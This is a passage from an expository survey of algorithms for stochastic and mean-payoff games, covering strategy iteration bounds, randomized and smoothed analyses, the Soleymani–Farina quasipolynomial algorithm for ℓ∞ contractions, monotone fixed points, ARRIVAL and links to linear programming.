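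| State | Who moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| a | Max | p or m |
| b | Max | s or q |
| m | Min | q or s |
| p | chance | target 0.4, loss 0.6 |
| s | chance | target 0.55, loss 0.45 |
| q | chance | target 0.3, a 0.5, loss 0.2 |

Suppose Max starts by moving from a to p and from b to s. State a is then worth 0.4, which makes q worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Min prefers q to s, so m is also worth 0.5. Max now checks each choice against these values. At a, moving to m looks better than moving to p (0.5 against 0.4), so Max switches to m. At b, s is still better than q, so Max keeps s.

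Min then responds to the new strategy. If Min kept moving to q, the token could return to a and reach q again, and a would be worth 0.6. Min does better by moving to s, which keeps the value of a at 0.55. The value of q has now risen to 0.575, so Max switches from s to q at b in the second round. No further switch helps, so Max's strategy is optimal.

| Max's strategy | Min's response | a | b | m | q |
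|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to p, b to s | m to q | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a to m, b to s | m to s | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| a to m, b to q | m to s | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.55 | 0.575 |

The values never fall from one round to the next, by the same argument as for the Hoffman–Karp method with the players' roles reversed. Since Max has finitely many strategies, the method must stop. Min's full best response matters because, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, switching both players greedily at once can fail to converge even on SSGs, as the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method does on simultaneous-move games.

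### Bounds when the discount factor is fixed

The number of strategies is exponential in the number of states, so proving that an algorithm terminates does not show that it is fast. Ye's proof that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for MDPs with fixed γ relied on linear programming, and nobody knew of a compact linear program for two-player games. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, replaced the linear-programming quantities with ones defined directly from the game. They lowered Ye's bound by a factor of n, the number of states, and showed that the improved bound also holds for two players. This gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for turn-based games with fixed γ. In 2026 Chatterjee and colleagues removed n from the logarithm in the bound.

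The table gives each bound on the number of rounds up to a constant factor, where m is the total number of actions. The last column uses a constant of 1, n = 1,000, m = 5,000 and γ = 0.9.

| Proof | Covers | Bound on rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye | MDPs | mn/(1 − γ) · log(n/(1 − γ)) | 460 million |
| Hansen and colleagues | MDPs and games | m/(1 − γ) · log(n/(1 − γ)) | 460,000 |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | MDPs and games | m/(1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ)) | 115,000 |

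The latest proof shows that the method regularly discards an action for good. An action's mistake is the amount a player loses by taking it once when both players play optimally afterwards. If the current strategies include an action with mistake δ, the current value of some state is off by at least δ. If no mistake exceeds δ, no value is off by more than δ/(1 − γ). Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, as in the Hoffman–Karp method. After enough rounds, this error is smaller than the largest mistake in the strategies at the start of those rounds, so the action with that mistake has been discarded and cannot return. For γ = 0.9, this takes 22 rounds. Fewer than m actions can be discarded, which gives the bound.

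Chatterjee and colleagues extend the argument to stopping SSGs. They replace γ with ρ, the long-run factor by which the probability that the game is still going shrinks at each step, under the pair of strategies that makes it shrink most slowly. If ρ is bounded away from 1, strategy iteration is strongly polynomial. In a chain of n states where the token moves forward or stays put with equal probability, ρ is 1/2. The older analysis of value iteration used the probability of finishing within n steps, which is only 2⁻ⁿ when the token starts at the far end of the chain.

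### Why exponential examples do not contradict the bounds

In 2009 Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds. The successive strategies act like a binary counter, passing through every setting of a row of bits, while the size of the game grows only polynomially with the number of bits. John Fearnley then found MDPs on which strategy iteration also takes exponentially many rounds. In these examples, strategy iteration uses the standard rule, named after Ronald Howard, which switches every state at once to the action that looks best.

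The examples have no discount factor, or one that depends on the input. For a parity game with 20 states, two actions in each, and priorities up to 10, the first reduction above produces rewards of up to 20¹⁰, about 10¹³, and the second then requires 1 − γ to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The resulting upper bound for strategy iteration is well over 10¹⁷ rounds, which is true but not useful, because Max has at most 2²⁰ strategies, about a million. According to *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026), another 2026 proof shows that Howard's rule can take exponentially many rounds even for a single agent with discounting and no chance moves, if γ is part of the input.

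Other switching rules can also be slow. In an MDP, switching one action is the same as one step, or pivot, of the simplex method on the corresponding linear program, so a game on which a switching rule is slow also yields a linear program on which the simplex method is slow. *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) lists four well-known rules that researchers have shown in this way not to be polynomial: random-edge, random-facet, Zadeh's and Cunningham's. Disser, Loho and colleagues have since proved further lower bounds that also apply to the simplex method.

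*Combinatorial simplex algorithms can solve mean payoff games* (2014) showed that a strongly polynomial simplex method of a suitable combinatorial kind would also solve mean-payoff games in strongly polynomial time. The November 2026 results on linear programming make this route look unpromising. A simplex method walks along the edges of a polyhedron, and the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows that on some polyhedra, two corners can be more than polynomially many edges apart. So a simplex method that must work from any starting corner can't be polynomial. A strongly polynomial algorithm of another kind does not automatically carry over to games.

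### Random choices

Random choices give a bound that is far below exponential and does not depend on γ. The simplest such algorithm, now called Random-Action-Removal, works on one player's strategy, say Max's:

1. Pick at random an action that the current strategy does not use, delete it from the game, and solve the smaller game by the same method.
2. If the deleted action would not improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is optimal in the full game.
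3. Otherwise, switch to the deleted action and run the method again on the full game from the improved strategy.

Suppose Max has n states with two actions each. Deleting an action settles the choice in one state, so the first recursive call deals with n − 1 states. The improved strategy is better than every strategy without the deleted action, so that action will stay in use. So will every other action whose deletion would have left Max with a worse best strategy. Because the deleted action was chosen at random, the second call has on average only about half the states left to settle. If it also dealt with n − 1 states, the work would double with each extra state and reach 2ⁿ. Let T(n) be the expected number of switches. Then T(n) is at most 1 + T(n − 1) plus the average of T(0), …, T(n − 1), which keeps it below e^(2√n). For n = 100, that bound is about 5 × 10⁸, while there are about 10³⁰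 strategies.

In 1995 Walter Ludwig proved a bound of e^(O(√n)) for games with two actions per state, where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Henrik Björklund and Sergei Vorobyov extended the algorithm to any number of actions, with a bound of e^(O(√(n ln(m/√n)))), where m now counts only one player's actions. In 2015 Thomas Hansen and Uri Zwick replaced √n inside the logarithm with n, but their algorithm was much more complicated. In July 2026 Zwick proved in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* that the earlier, simpler algorithm already achieves this better bound. The previous analysis treated games as general optimisation problems and ignored that a strategy uses exactly one action per state. When the number of actions per state is bounded, the new analysis improves the bound from e^(O(√(n ln n))) to e^(O(√n)). Zwick worked out some steps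 of the proof with the help of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### Few chance states

An SSG without chance states is easy to solve, since a backward search from the target finds every state from which Max can force a win. Gimbert and Horn showed that SSGs remain easy to solve when they have only a few chance states. Between visits to chance states, the players compete only over which chance state the token reaches next. Their algorithm guesses an order of the chance states from worst to best for Max. Given this order, a backward search finds the best chance state that Max can force the token to reach from each position. The algorithm then computes the resulting values and checks that they match the guessed order. It also checks that every chance state can lead directly to something ranked higher, which rules out endless loops.

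In the small graph above, the order p, q, s fails because Min would move from m to q, and the loop through a would then make q worth 0.6, more than the 0.55 of s. The order p, s, q works because it gives values of 0.4, 0.55 and 0.575, which increase as required.

The k chance states can be ordered in k! ways, and checking each order takes polynomial time. Ten chance states have about 3.6 million orders, however many other states the game has. In *Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions* (2011), Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen used value iteration to reduce the factor k! to 2ᵏ for games in which every chance state is a fair coin toss. Auger and colleagues later proved that every known form of strategy iteration meets the same 2ᵏ bound on such games. Under any strategy, the values are fractions whose denominators are limited by the number of chance states, so improvements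 cannot be arbitrarily small.

These results do not help with mean-payoff games, because the reduction to an SSG adds a chance state after every move.

### Noisy rewards

Strategy iteration is usually fast in practice, despite Friedmann's examples. The simplex method behaves similarly, and Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why. It measures the running time on a worst-case input after small random changes to its numbers. The running time is allowed to grow polynomially as these changes get smaller.

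For games, the adversary chooses the graph and rewards between −1 and 1, and then independent noise, such as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, is added to each reward. The graph does not change, and there are no chance moves. A 2011 paper claimed polynomial smoothed time for mean-payoff games, but the claim was later retracted. *Smoothed Analysis of Deterministic Discounted and Mean-Payoff Games* (Loff and Skomra, 2024) gave the first correct result. It proved that a variant of strategy iteration runs in time polynomial in n and 1/σ with high probability if the graph is ergodic, meaning that the two players do not have separate regions in which each can trap the token.

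Two papers removed this restriction independently in October 2026. *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026) showed that the 2024 algorithm works on every graph with high probability, and gave value-iteration algorithms with the same guarantee. Asadi and colleagues also covered every graph, and bounded the expected running time as well. The bound on expected time is the stronger guarantee, because a few exponentially slow instances could make the expected time exponential even if most instances were fast. This matters because the noise is drawn only once, so a user who meets a slow instance cannot draw again.

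Strategy iteration is usually fast on noisy mean-payoff games because noise makes near-ties between strategies unlikely. Such a game then usually has the same optimal strategies as a discounted game with a discount factor γ for which 1/(1 − γ) is only polynomially large, and strategy iteration solves that discounted game quickly.

Noise of this kind does not make every hard case easy. If rewards encode the priorities of a parity game and are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the rewards for low priorities are exponentially small. Any noticeable noise outweighs them, so the perturbed game no longer represents the original one. Chance moves also cause difficulty. In 2023 Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis found MDPs with chance moves on which Howard's rule needs more than polynomially many rounds even after the rewards are perturbed. Asadi and colleagues conclude that their own result cannot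 extend to stochastic games. This conclusion is about Howard's rule, as Loff and Skomra had pointed out in 2024, and does not rule out other ways of switching.

### Values without strategies

Once the values of a discounted turn-based game are known, choosing an action in each state that attains the maximum or minimum in the one-step equation gives optimal strategies. This fails for mean-payoff games. Suppose Max can move from state x to y or z, and Min can move from state y to x or z. The moves from x to y and from y to x each pay −1. All other moves, including one from z back to itself, pay 0.

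Every state here has value 0, because Max can go to z and stay there. The values therefore do not distinguish between Max's two moves, but moving to y is a mistake because Min can keep returning to x, for an average of −1. Knowing an optimal strategy for Min may not help either. Moving from y to z is optimal for Min, and against that strategy Max loses nothing by going to y first.

Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, proved in October that this difficulty is general. Finding optimal strategies when all the values are known is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. This holds even if every value is 0 or the input includes an optimal strategy for one player. Marcello Mamino had proved a similar result for games with chance moves, but that method did not carry over to games without them.

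The proof constructs, from an arbitrary game, a new game in which every state has the original game's highest value, without computing that value. It then combines the new game with its negation, so that the two values average to 0. A method that finds strategies in games of value 0 then works on the combined game, and using it repeatedly solves the original game piece by piece.

If mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time, as the algorithm Kalai reported implies, then optimal strategies can also be recovered from the values in polynomial time. The reduction still means that the values alone are little help in finding a strategy. A player also needs each state's bias, which measures the gains and losses made before play settles into its long-run average. In the example, x and z have bias 0 and y has bias −1. Moving from x to y gives −1 and leads to a bias of −1, for a total of −2,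 while moving to z gives a total of 0, so z is the better move.

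## How were turn-based games solved in quasipolynomial time?

The quasipolynomial algorithms of 2026 mostly search for the one list of values that Shapley's operator leaves unchanged, whereas strategy iteration searches among strategies.

If the rewards are scaled so that every value lies between 0 and 1, a list of estimates for a game with d states is a point x in a d-dimensional cube, and Shapley's operator is a map f from the cube to itself. The distance between two points in the maximum norm, or ℓ∞ norm, is the largest difference in any coordinate. A map that multiplies distances by at most 1 − γ′ has contraction gap γ′, which for Shapley's operator is 1 − γ. The reductions from parity and mean-payoff games make this gap exponentially small, which makes value iteration too slow. The running time of a fast algorithm has to depend on log(1/γ′), which is roughly the number of digits in γ′,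 rather than on 1/γ′.

With one state, bisection achieves this. The earlier state, which pays 1 per step forever with γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, has value 1 after rescaling. One round of value iteration raises an estimate of 1/2 by only 2⁻⁵¹. Bisection uses only the direction of that step, which shows that the value is above 1/2. It then discards the lower half of the interval, and fifty evaluations locate the value to within 2⁻⁵⁰.

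With two states, the direction can be wrong. Suppose f sends (x, y) to (0.99y, 0.5), so that the fixed point is (0.495, 0.5). At the point (0.6, 0.9), f gives 0.891 for the first coordinate, which suggests moving up from 0.6, although the fixed point lies below it. This happens because the estimate for y is too high.

The function f always moves the coordinate with the largest error towards the fixed point, because if that error is r, then f(x) is within (1 − γ′)r of the fixed point in every coordinate. In the example, this coordinate is y, and f correctly moves it down. However, we don't know in advance which coordinate has the largest error.

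### Parity games and the limits of the 2017 method

*Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave the first quasipolynomial algorithm for this family of games. It solves parity games with n states and m priorities in time O(n^(log m + 6)), without using contractions. The previous bound was n^(O(√n)). For n = 1,000 and m = 10, the two bounds are about 10²⁸ and 10⁹⁵, ignoring the hidden constants.

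The algorithm follows a play and looks for evidence of a loop whose highest priority is even, since repeating such a loop for ever wins for Max. It stores only about log n numbers, because storing the whole play would take far too many records. The number in position k is a priority that summarises a chain of 2ᵏ moments in the play, chosen so that the highest priority between each moment and the next is even. Shorter chains can merge into longer ones. Once a chain has more than n moments, some state occurs in it twice, which gives the loop. There are about m^(log n), or equivalently n^(log m), possible records. Pairing each state with each record turns the parity game into a reachability game of quasipolynomial size, which a backward search solves.

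One priority can summarise a long stretch of play because the highest priority in two joined stretches is the larger of their highest priorities. Mean-payoff games depend on sums, and one large loss can cancel many small gains, so the records would have to hold running totals. The number of possible totals grows with the largest reward W, which is exponential in its number of digits. Later quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games have the same limitation, because they all rely on a structure called a universal tree, and the corresponding structure for mean-payoff games has a size nearly proportional to W.

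### Few evaluations, chosen slowly

Progress on the other games came from contractions. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, build on their earlier discovery that O(d log(1/ε)) queries, or evaluations of f, are enough to find an ε-approximate fixed point, meaning a point that f moves by at most ε. For 100 states and ε = 2⁻⁵⁰, this is a constant times 5,000 queries, regardless of γ′.

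The bound follows from the rule about the worst coordinate. Each queried point divides the cube into 2d pyramids whose tips meet there, two for each coordinate. The fixed point lies in one of the worst coordinate's two pyramids, on the side towards which f moves. Each query therefore eliminates half of the pyramids, the one in each pair that f moves away from. The algorithm tracks the remaining region and always queries a balanced point of it, where every possible answer removes a fixed fraction of the volume. The volume has to fall from 1 to about εᵈ, which takes O(d log(1/ε)) queries.

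Choosing the queries took most of the time in the original method, which found a balanced point by brute force in up to (1/ε)ᵈ steps, or 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ in the example. Value iteration with a contraction gap of 2⁻⁵⁰ would finish far sooner. A balanced point is the fixed point of a second map, and Chen and colleagues later noticed that this map never increases ℓ∞ distances. Older algorithms for such maps can therefore find a nearly balanced point, which cuts the total time to (d log(1/ε))^(O(d)).

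That is still exponential in d, but a decomposition theorem in the same work made a faster algorithm possible. The method splits the coordinates into two groups, and an outer solver works on the second group. Whenever the outer solver queries a point q, an inner solver holds the second group at q and finds an approximate fixed point in the first group. The outer solver then receives the second group's coordinates of f, evaluated at the point that combines q with the inner solver's result.

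The inner problem may have many approximate solutions, and an unlucky series of choices among them could give the outer solver answers that no map of the right kind would produce. Chen and colleagues therefore require each new inner solution to be no farther from any earlier one than the corresponding outer queries are from each other. In the maximum norm, each of these requirements confines the solution to a box. Boxes that overlap in pairs all share a common point, so some point always meets every requirement.

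The number of queries for the whole problem is the product of the numbers for the two groups, but the time spent choosing queries does not multiply in the same way. Andrei Feodorov and Sebastian Haslebacher used this difference to balance the number of queries against the time spent choosing them. With √d groups of √d coordinates, choosing queries within a group takes time (d log(1/ε))^(O(√d)). The product of the √d polynomial query bounds has the same form, and so does the total time. This gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for SSGs and mean-payoff games. The earlier subexponential algorithms, such as Random-Action-Removal, were all randomized.

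### The Soleymani–Farina algorithm

In October 2026 the exponent fell again, from roughly √d to log² d. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, find a point within ε of the fixed point of any ℓ∞ contraction in time at most

log(1/(γ′ε))^(C log² d),

where C is a constant. For games, log(1/(γ′ε)) is polynomial in the input size, and the bound is then quasipolynomial.

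The outer loop maintains a cube of side D that contains the fixed point. In each round, it moves one of the two faces in every coordinate inwards by D/8, so the side shrinks by a factor of 7/8. The fixed point is at least D/2 away from one face of each pair, so that face can safely move. About 5.2 rounds halve the side, and 260 rounds reduce it from 1 to 2⁻⁵⁰.

The main task is deciding which face to move. The algorithm labels faces "close" or "far" according to their distance from the fixed point. If the lower face in some coordinate is labeled "far", the algorithm moves it up, and if it is labeled "close", the algorithm moves the upper face down. The label only has to be right when the fixed point is within D/8 of one of the two faces, because otherwise either move is safe.

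#### Weak labels from half the coordinates

The first step produces labels that are reliable only for faces whose distances are very near the smallest or the largest. It has to work on boxes with unequal sides because a later step shifts individual faces. Let t be the box's median half-width. Call a coordinate narrow if its half-width is below t and wide if it is above t. Each group contains at most half the coordinates.

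1. Hold all other coordinates at the centre of the box and solve for the narrow ones, by calling the whole algorithm on this smaller problem. Then do the same for the wide ones.
2. Combine the answers into a candidate point x. Adjust each narrow coordinate, if necessary, so that it is at most t from both its faces, and each wide coordinate so that it is at least t from both. Leave coordinates of median width at the centre.
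3. Compute f(x). If it is almost equal to x, the search is over. Otherwise, label a face "far" if f(x) is at least t away from it, and "close" if not.

For example, the map f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (0.9x₃, 0.5, 0.6) has the fixed point (0.54, 0.5, 0.6). Suppose the box is centred at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with half-widths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so that t = 0.2. With x₃ held at 0.5, the narrow coordinate is x₁ = 0.45. The wide coordinate is x₃ = 0.6. The candidate is therefore (0.45, 0.5, 0.6), which f sends to the fixed point. The upper face in the first coordinate, at 0.6, is 0.06 from the fixed point and is labelled "close". The lower face in the third coordinate, at 0.2, is 0.4 away and is labelled "far". Both labels are correct, since these are the closest and farthest faces from the fixed point.

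In this example f(x) equals the fixed point. In general it does not, but the closest and farthest faces are still labeled correctly. Let r be the largest error in the candidate. Soleymani and Farina prove that the closest face is at most t − r from the fixed point and the farthest is at least t + r. Distances measured from f(x) are off by at most (1 − γ′)r, which is less than r, so the measured distance is still below t for the closest face and above t for the farthest.

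The recursion guarantees this separation. Suppose the largest error is in a narrow coordinate. The candidate is at most t from both faces in that coordinate, so an error of r puts the fixed point within t − r of one of them. The candidate's narrow coordinates are close to where the fixed point would be if the other coordinates were at their centres. If they are off by r, some other coordinate of the fixed point must be more than r from its centre. That coordinate has a half-width of at least t, so one of its faces is more than t + r from the fixed point. The adjustment in step 2 can also cause the error, but then the fixed point lies beyond the limit of the adjustment, at least t + r from a face. The argument for a wide coordinate is symmetric. In a coordinate of median width, the candidate is t from both faces, so an error of r puts the fixed point t − r from one face and t + r from the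 other.

However, the labels are guaranteed only for faces within a tiny margin, about γ′²ε/8, of the smallest or largest distance. If γ′ and ε are both 2⁻⁵⁰, this margin is about 2⁻¹⁵³, but the outer loop needs a margin of D/8. Repeatedly shifting the faces slightly and requesting new labels could widen the margin, but this would take around 2¹⁵⁰ steps.

#### Stronger labels from a vote

Boosting, a machine learning method due to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, turns a weak predictor into a reliable one by taking votes. Suppose first that the true labels are known. Every face starts with weight 1. After each vote, a face's weight is multiplied by √3 if its label was wrong and divided by √3 if it was right. If the wrong labels in each vote carry at most a quarter of the total weight, each update multiplies the total by at most √3/2, or about 0.87. If at least half the votes on a face are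 wrong, its weight is at least 1. So once the total drops below 1, the majority is right about every face. With 200 faces, 37 votes are enough.

The true labels are unknown here, so the algorithm cannot calculate the weight of the wrong labels. Instead, it keeps an upper bound, or budget, on the weight of the faces near each extreme and tests how concentrated that weight is. To get labels with margin τ, it calls itself 64 times with margin τ/32, each time temporarily moving the faces labelled "far" closer to the fixed point by τ/32. It does the same in the other direction for the faces labelled "close".

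If the share of the weight budget within τ/4 of the extreme never exceeds three quarters, all 64 calls label the farthest faces correctly, and those faces move so far that the algorithm can permanently label them "far". If the share exceeds three quarters at some point, a single call with margin τ/2 labels all the weight in that range correctly. At most a quarter of the budget is then mislabeled, which is what boosting needs. The algorithm does not need to know which case holds, because it runs both procedures, and Soleymani and Farina show that one of them always works.

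#### Where log² d comes from

Let A(P, τ) be the number of rounds of voting needed for margin τ when the two budgets have product P. A round makes 128 calls with P reduced by a quarter and one call with τ halved, and then continues with P reduced by a quarter. This gives

A(P, τ) ≤ 1 + A(P, τ/2) + 129 · A(3P/4, τ).

The product P starts at (2d)², since a box has 2d faces, and the recursion ends when P falls below 1. P can therefore be reduced only about k = O(log d) times. The margin can halve about h times, where h is on the order of log(1/(γ′ε)). Each path through the recursion contains at most h halvings and at most k reductions of P, and only the reductions branch, so the total is at most (130(h + 1))ᵏ. The large number h appears only in the base and the exponent k is small, which gives labelling a complexity of log(1/(γ′ε))^(O(log d)).

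Computing weak labels requires solving problems with half as many coordinates, which need labels of their own. After about log₂ d halvings, only one coordinate is left, and bisection solves the problem. Each level multiplies the work by a factor of log(1/(γ′ε))^(O(log d)), and the product of log₂ d such factors has exponent O(log² d). Each level also tightens the required precision from ε to γ′²ε/2, but this adds only about 2 log₂(1/γ′) + 1 binary digits.

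This algorithm is unlikely to be practical for real problems. For a game with 100 states, k can be 38, and the bound for a single labelling then includes a factor of 130³⁸, or about 10⁸⁰.

### Exact and approximate answers

An approximate fixed point is enough to solve an SSG exactly, because the values of a turn-based game are rational. In an SSG they are fractions with denominators no larger than some number M with polynomially many digits. Two different fractions like this differ by at least 1/M², so an estimate with an error below 1/(2M²) identifies the right one. Giving every move a small enough extra chance of losing, as Condon did, makes the map a contraction and keeps the estimate accurate enough. Both γ′ and ε are exponentially small here, but the bound depends only on their logarithms.

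Because of the polynomial-time equivalences between turn-based games, the result also applies to mean-payoff, discounted and parity games with chance moves, and therefore to the same games without chance moves. According to Soleymani and Farina, it also covers problems that look different, such as energy games, in which a player must keep a running total from falling below zero.

The same algorithm works for Shapley's operator for simultaneous moves, since that is also an ℓ∞ contraction. But the value of the example game with simultaneous moves, (√17 − 3)/2, is irrational, so rounding to a fraction cannot give it exactly. The algorithm approximates such values to polynomially many digits in quasipolynomial time.

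### OpenAI's algorithms and monotone maps

OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games at the same time. An unreleased internal model produced them, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them among 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7. The deterministic algorithms cover mean-payoff games, mean-payoff games with chance moves, and mean-payoff parity games, in which a player must also satisfy a parity condition. Another algorithm, for ordinary mean-payoff games, is randomized. Mean-payoff games with chance moves are equivalent to SSGs, so the algorithm for them also solves SSGs. Soleymani and Farina worked on their algorithm for several months and used AI to explore ideas.

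OpenAI's algorithms use the structure of the games, in particular monotonicity, which means that raising the estimates for some states never lowers the result of Shapley's operator in any state. The Soleymani–Farina algorithm needs only a contraction that it can evaluate, and this contraction need not be monotone or come from a game.

Monotonicity is useful because a single query can sometimes show the direction of the fixed point in every coordinate. If one application of f raises or preserves every estimate, so does every later application, and the fixed point is at least as high as the current estimate in every state. A theorem of Alfred Tarski guarantees that a monotone map from a finite grid to itself has a fixed point, even if the map is not a contraction. In 2020 Kousha Etessami, Christos Papadimitriou, Aviad Rubinstein and Mihalis Yannakakis reduced both SSGs and the approximation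 of Shapley's games to finding such a fixed point.

Rounding each coordinate of the output of Shapley's operator down to a grid with spacing δ gives a map from the grid to itself. Rounding preserves monotonicity. If the rounded map leaves a point unchanged, the original operator moves it by less than δ, so the point is within δ/γ′ of the true values. An exponentially fine grid makes this error as small as needed. Such a grid has an exponential number N of positions along each axis, but log N is only polynomial.

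Binary search finds a fixed point of a monotone map in one dimension with about log N queries. In d dimensions, the standard method took about (log N)ᵈ queries. In October 2026, Xi Chen, Ruiquan Gao and colleagues found a method that needs O(5ᵈ (log N)^⌈log d⌉) queries. They also proved that every method, even a randomised one, needs (log N)^(Ω(log d)) queries on some monotone maps, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. This lower bound holds even for maps with a single fixed point.

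For d = 64 and log₂ N = 50, the expression (log₂ N)^(log₂ d) is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, ignoring the hidden constant. The query bound for contractions, d log(1/ε), is 3,200 at the same precision. An algorithm that uses only the fact that the game's operator is monotone therefore cannot run in polynomial time. It could still run in quasipolynomial time, and the lower bound does not apply to algorithms that also use the contraction property or the game's description.

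### ARRIVAL, a puzzle without players

A related problem called ARRIVAL shows the value of reading the description. Fan and Kim (2026) found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in November, in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for ARRIVAL*. In this problem, a token moves through a directed graph, leaving each vertex alternately by its first and second exits, and the question is whether it ever reaches a given destination. Nobody makes any choices, so one could follow the token, but this can take exponentially long. In a chain of 50 vertices where the first exit always leads back to the start and the second leads onwards, the token leaves the start 2⁵⁰ times.

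ARRIVAL is in NP ∩ coNP, like the decision problem for SSGs, and its best general algorithm had been subexponential. It also reduces to finding the fixed point of a contraction whose gap may be exponentially small. This contraction uses the ℓ₁ norm, which sums the absolute differences in all coordinates, so the algorithms for the maximum norm do not apply directly.

Fan and Kim begin by replacing each switch with an average that sends half the tokens through each exit. The averaged switch agrees with the real one after every even number of departures. After eight, for example, both have sent four tokens each way, but after seven, the real switch has sent four one way and three the other, while the averaged one has sent 3.5 each way. The algorithm can therefore treat each pair of departures separately. It solves the averaged system, checks the answer against the real switching rule, and, if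 the check fails, restores the real rule at every vertex for the pair of departures that contains the current estimate.

Each failed check leads to a repair that restores the correct pair for at least one vertex that lacked it, so a graph with n vertices needs at most n repairs, however long the token's walk. The whole computation takes O(n⁵) arithmetic operations when each vertex has two exits. The method does not transfer to games as it stands, because the equations for ARRIVAL contain no maximum or minimum, while those for games do.

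### Linear programming and the question of polynomial time

Two older reductions connect mean-payoff games with linear programming, and the breakthroughs of November 2026 bear on both.

The first, by Sven Schewe in 2009, avoids the problem that a linear program cannot maximise for one player and minimise for the other. It replaces each value v with Bᵛ, where B is a huge number, so adding a reward w becomes multiplying by the constant Bʷ. A maximum becomes nearly a sum, since B³ + B⁵ is almost the same as B⁵, and linear constraints can express the minimum. The program has polynomially many variables and constraints, but its coefficients have exponentially many digits.

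OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic operations it needs does not grow with the length of the coefficients. It can therefore solve Schewe's linear programs, and so mean-payoff games, in polynomially many operations. This is polynomial time only on an imaginary computer that handles numbers of any length in one step. For example, starting from 2, fifty squarings produce 2^(2⁵⁰), which a real computer would need about 140 terabytes to store.

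In their 2014 reduction, Xavier Allamigeon, Pascal Benchimol, Stéphane Gaubert and Michael Joswig avoided the long numbers by treating B as a symbol and calculating with exponents. This fails when leading terms cancel, because the exponents alone do not determine the sign of an expression in which B⁵ is subtracted from B⁵. A combinatorial simplex method avoids the problem because it needs only the signs of certain determinants, and the exponents give these signs after a suitable perturbation. The reduction therefore needs a simplex method of this kind, not just any strongly polynomial algorithm. The new algorithm would work in the reduction only if all its comparisons could be decided in a similar way.

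The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture rules out a polynomial simplex method that walks along edges, and also some methods that take larger steps. Huiberts explains that some polyhedra require more than polynomially many steps even if each step can jump to any other corner of the same face, as long as the dimension of these faces grows more slowly than any power of the polyhedron's size. The smallest example has dimension 10^(10¹⁹), so it has little bearing on practical computation. The disproof also leaves open whether some simplex method is fast on the particular linear programs that come from games, and such a method would be enough for the 2014 reduction.

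So neither reduction turns the November results into a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games. In October, Dorfman and Zwick called the existence of such an algorithm a major open problem, and Chen and colleagues still described the question as open in early November. Later that month, Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games, which settles the question for SSGs and the games that reduce to them.

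The quasipolynomial algorithm does not solve Soleymani and Farina's general problem of finding an approximate fixed point of any ℓ∞ contraction in time polynomial in d, log(1/ε) and log(1/γ′). Shapley's operator for simultaneous-move games is such a contraction, but the algorithm relies on players taking turns, so it does not apply there. A polynomial-time method for all ℓ∞ contractions would also approximate the values of simultaneous-move games in polynomial time.

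## What is harder when players move at the same time?

In a discounted zero-sum game, both players have stationary optimal strategies whether or not they take turns, and the quasipolynomial algorithm of 2026 approximates the value in either case. When players move simultaneously, however, the exact value may be irrational, so rounding a good estimate does not find it. Without discounting, near-optimal play in simultaneous-move games may also require memory, or probabilities too small to write down.

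### Exact values and square roots

An exact algorithm cannot print all the digits of a value such as (√17 − 3)/2, so it usually describes the number by giving a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and an interval in which the number is the polynomial's only root. For the earlier example game, the polynomial z² + 3z − 2 and the interval from 0 to 1 are enough.

Every stochastic game with rational data has values of this kind, called algebraic numbers, but the polynomial can have a very high degree. In *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012) proved that the values of a discounted game with N states and m actions per player have degree at most (2m + 5)ᴺ. They also constructed games in which the degree is mᴺ⁻¹, which is more than a billion for two actions and 31 states.

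Asking only whether the value is at least a given rational number avoids the long output. But Etessami and Yannakakis (2008), in *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games*, showed that this question is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, even for finite games in which one player tries to reach a target. The square-root-sum problem is to decide, for whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b, whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at least b. The two sides can be very close. For example, √2 + √1128 is about 34.99992, which is very hard to tell from 35 without computing several digits. With more terms the gap may be far smaller, and the known bounds on it are so weak that a safe comparison may need exponentially many digits. Nobody knows whether the square-root-sum problem is even in NP.

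A small game shows where the square roots come from. The row player wants to win, and s is a probability between 0 and 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | win | lose |
| Bottom | lose | win with probability s, otherwise play again |

If the game is worth v, the bottom-right cell is worth d = s + (1 − s)v. The formula for diagonal tables gives v = d/(1 + d), whose positive solution is v = (√s − s)/(1 − s). For s = 1/2, the value is √2 − 1.

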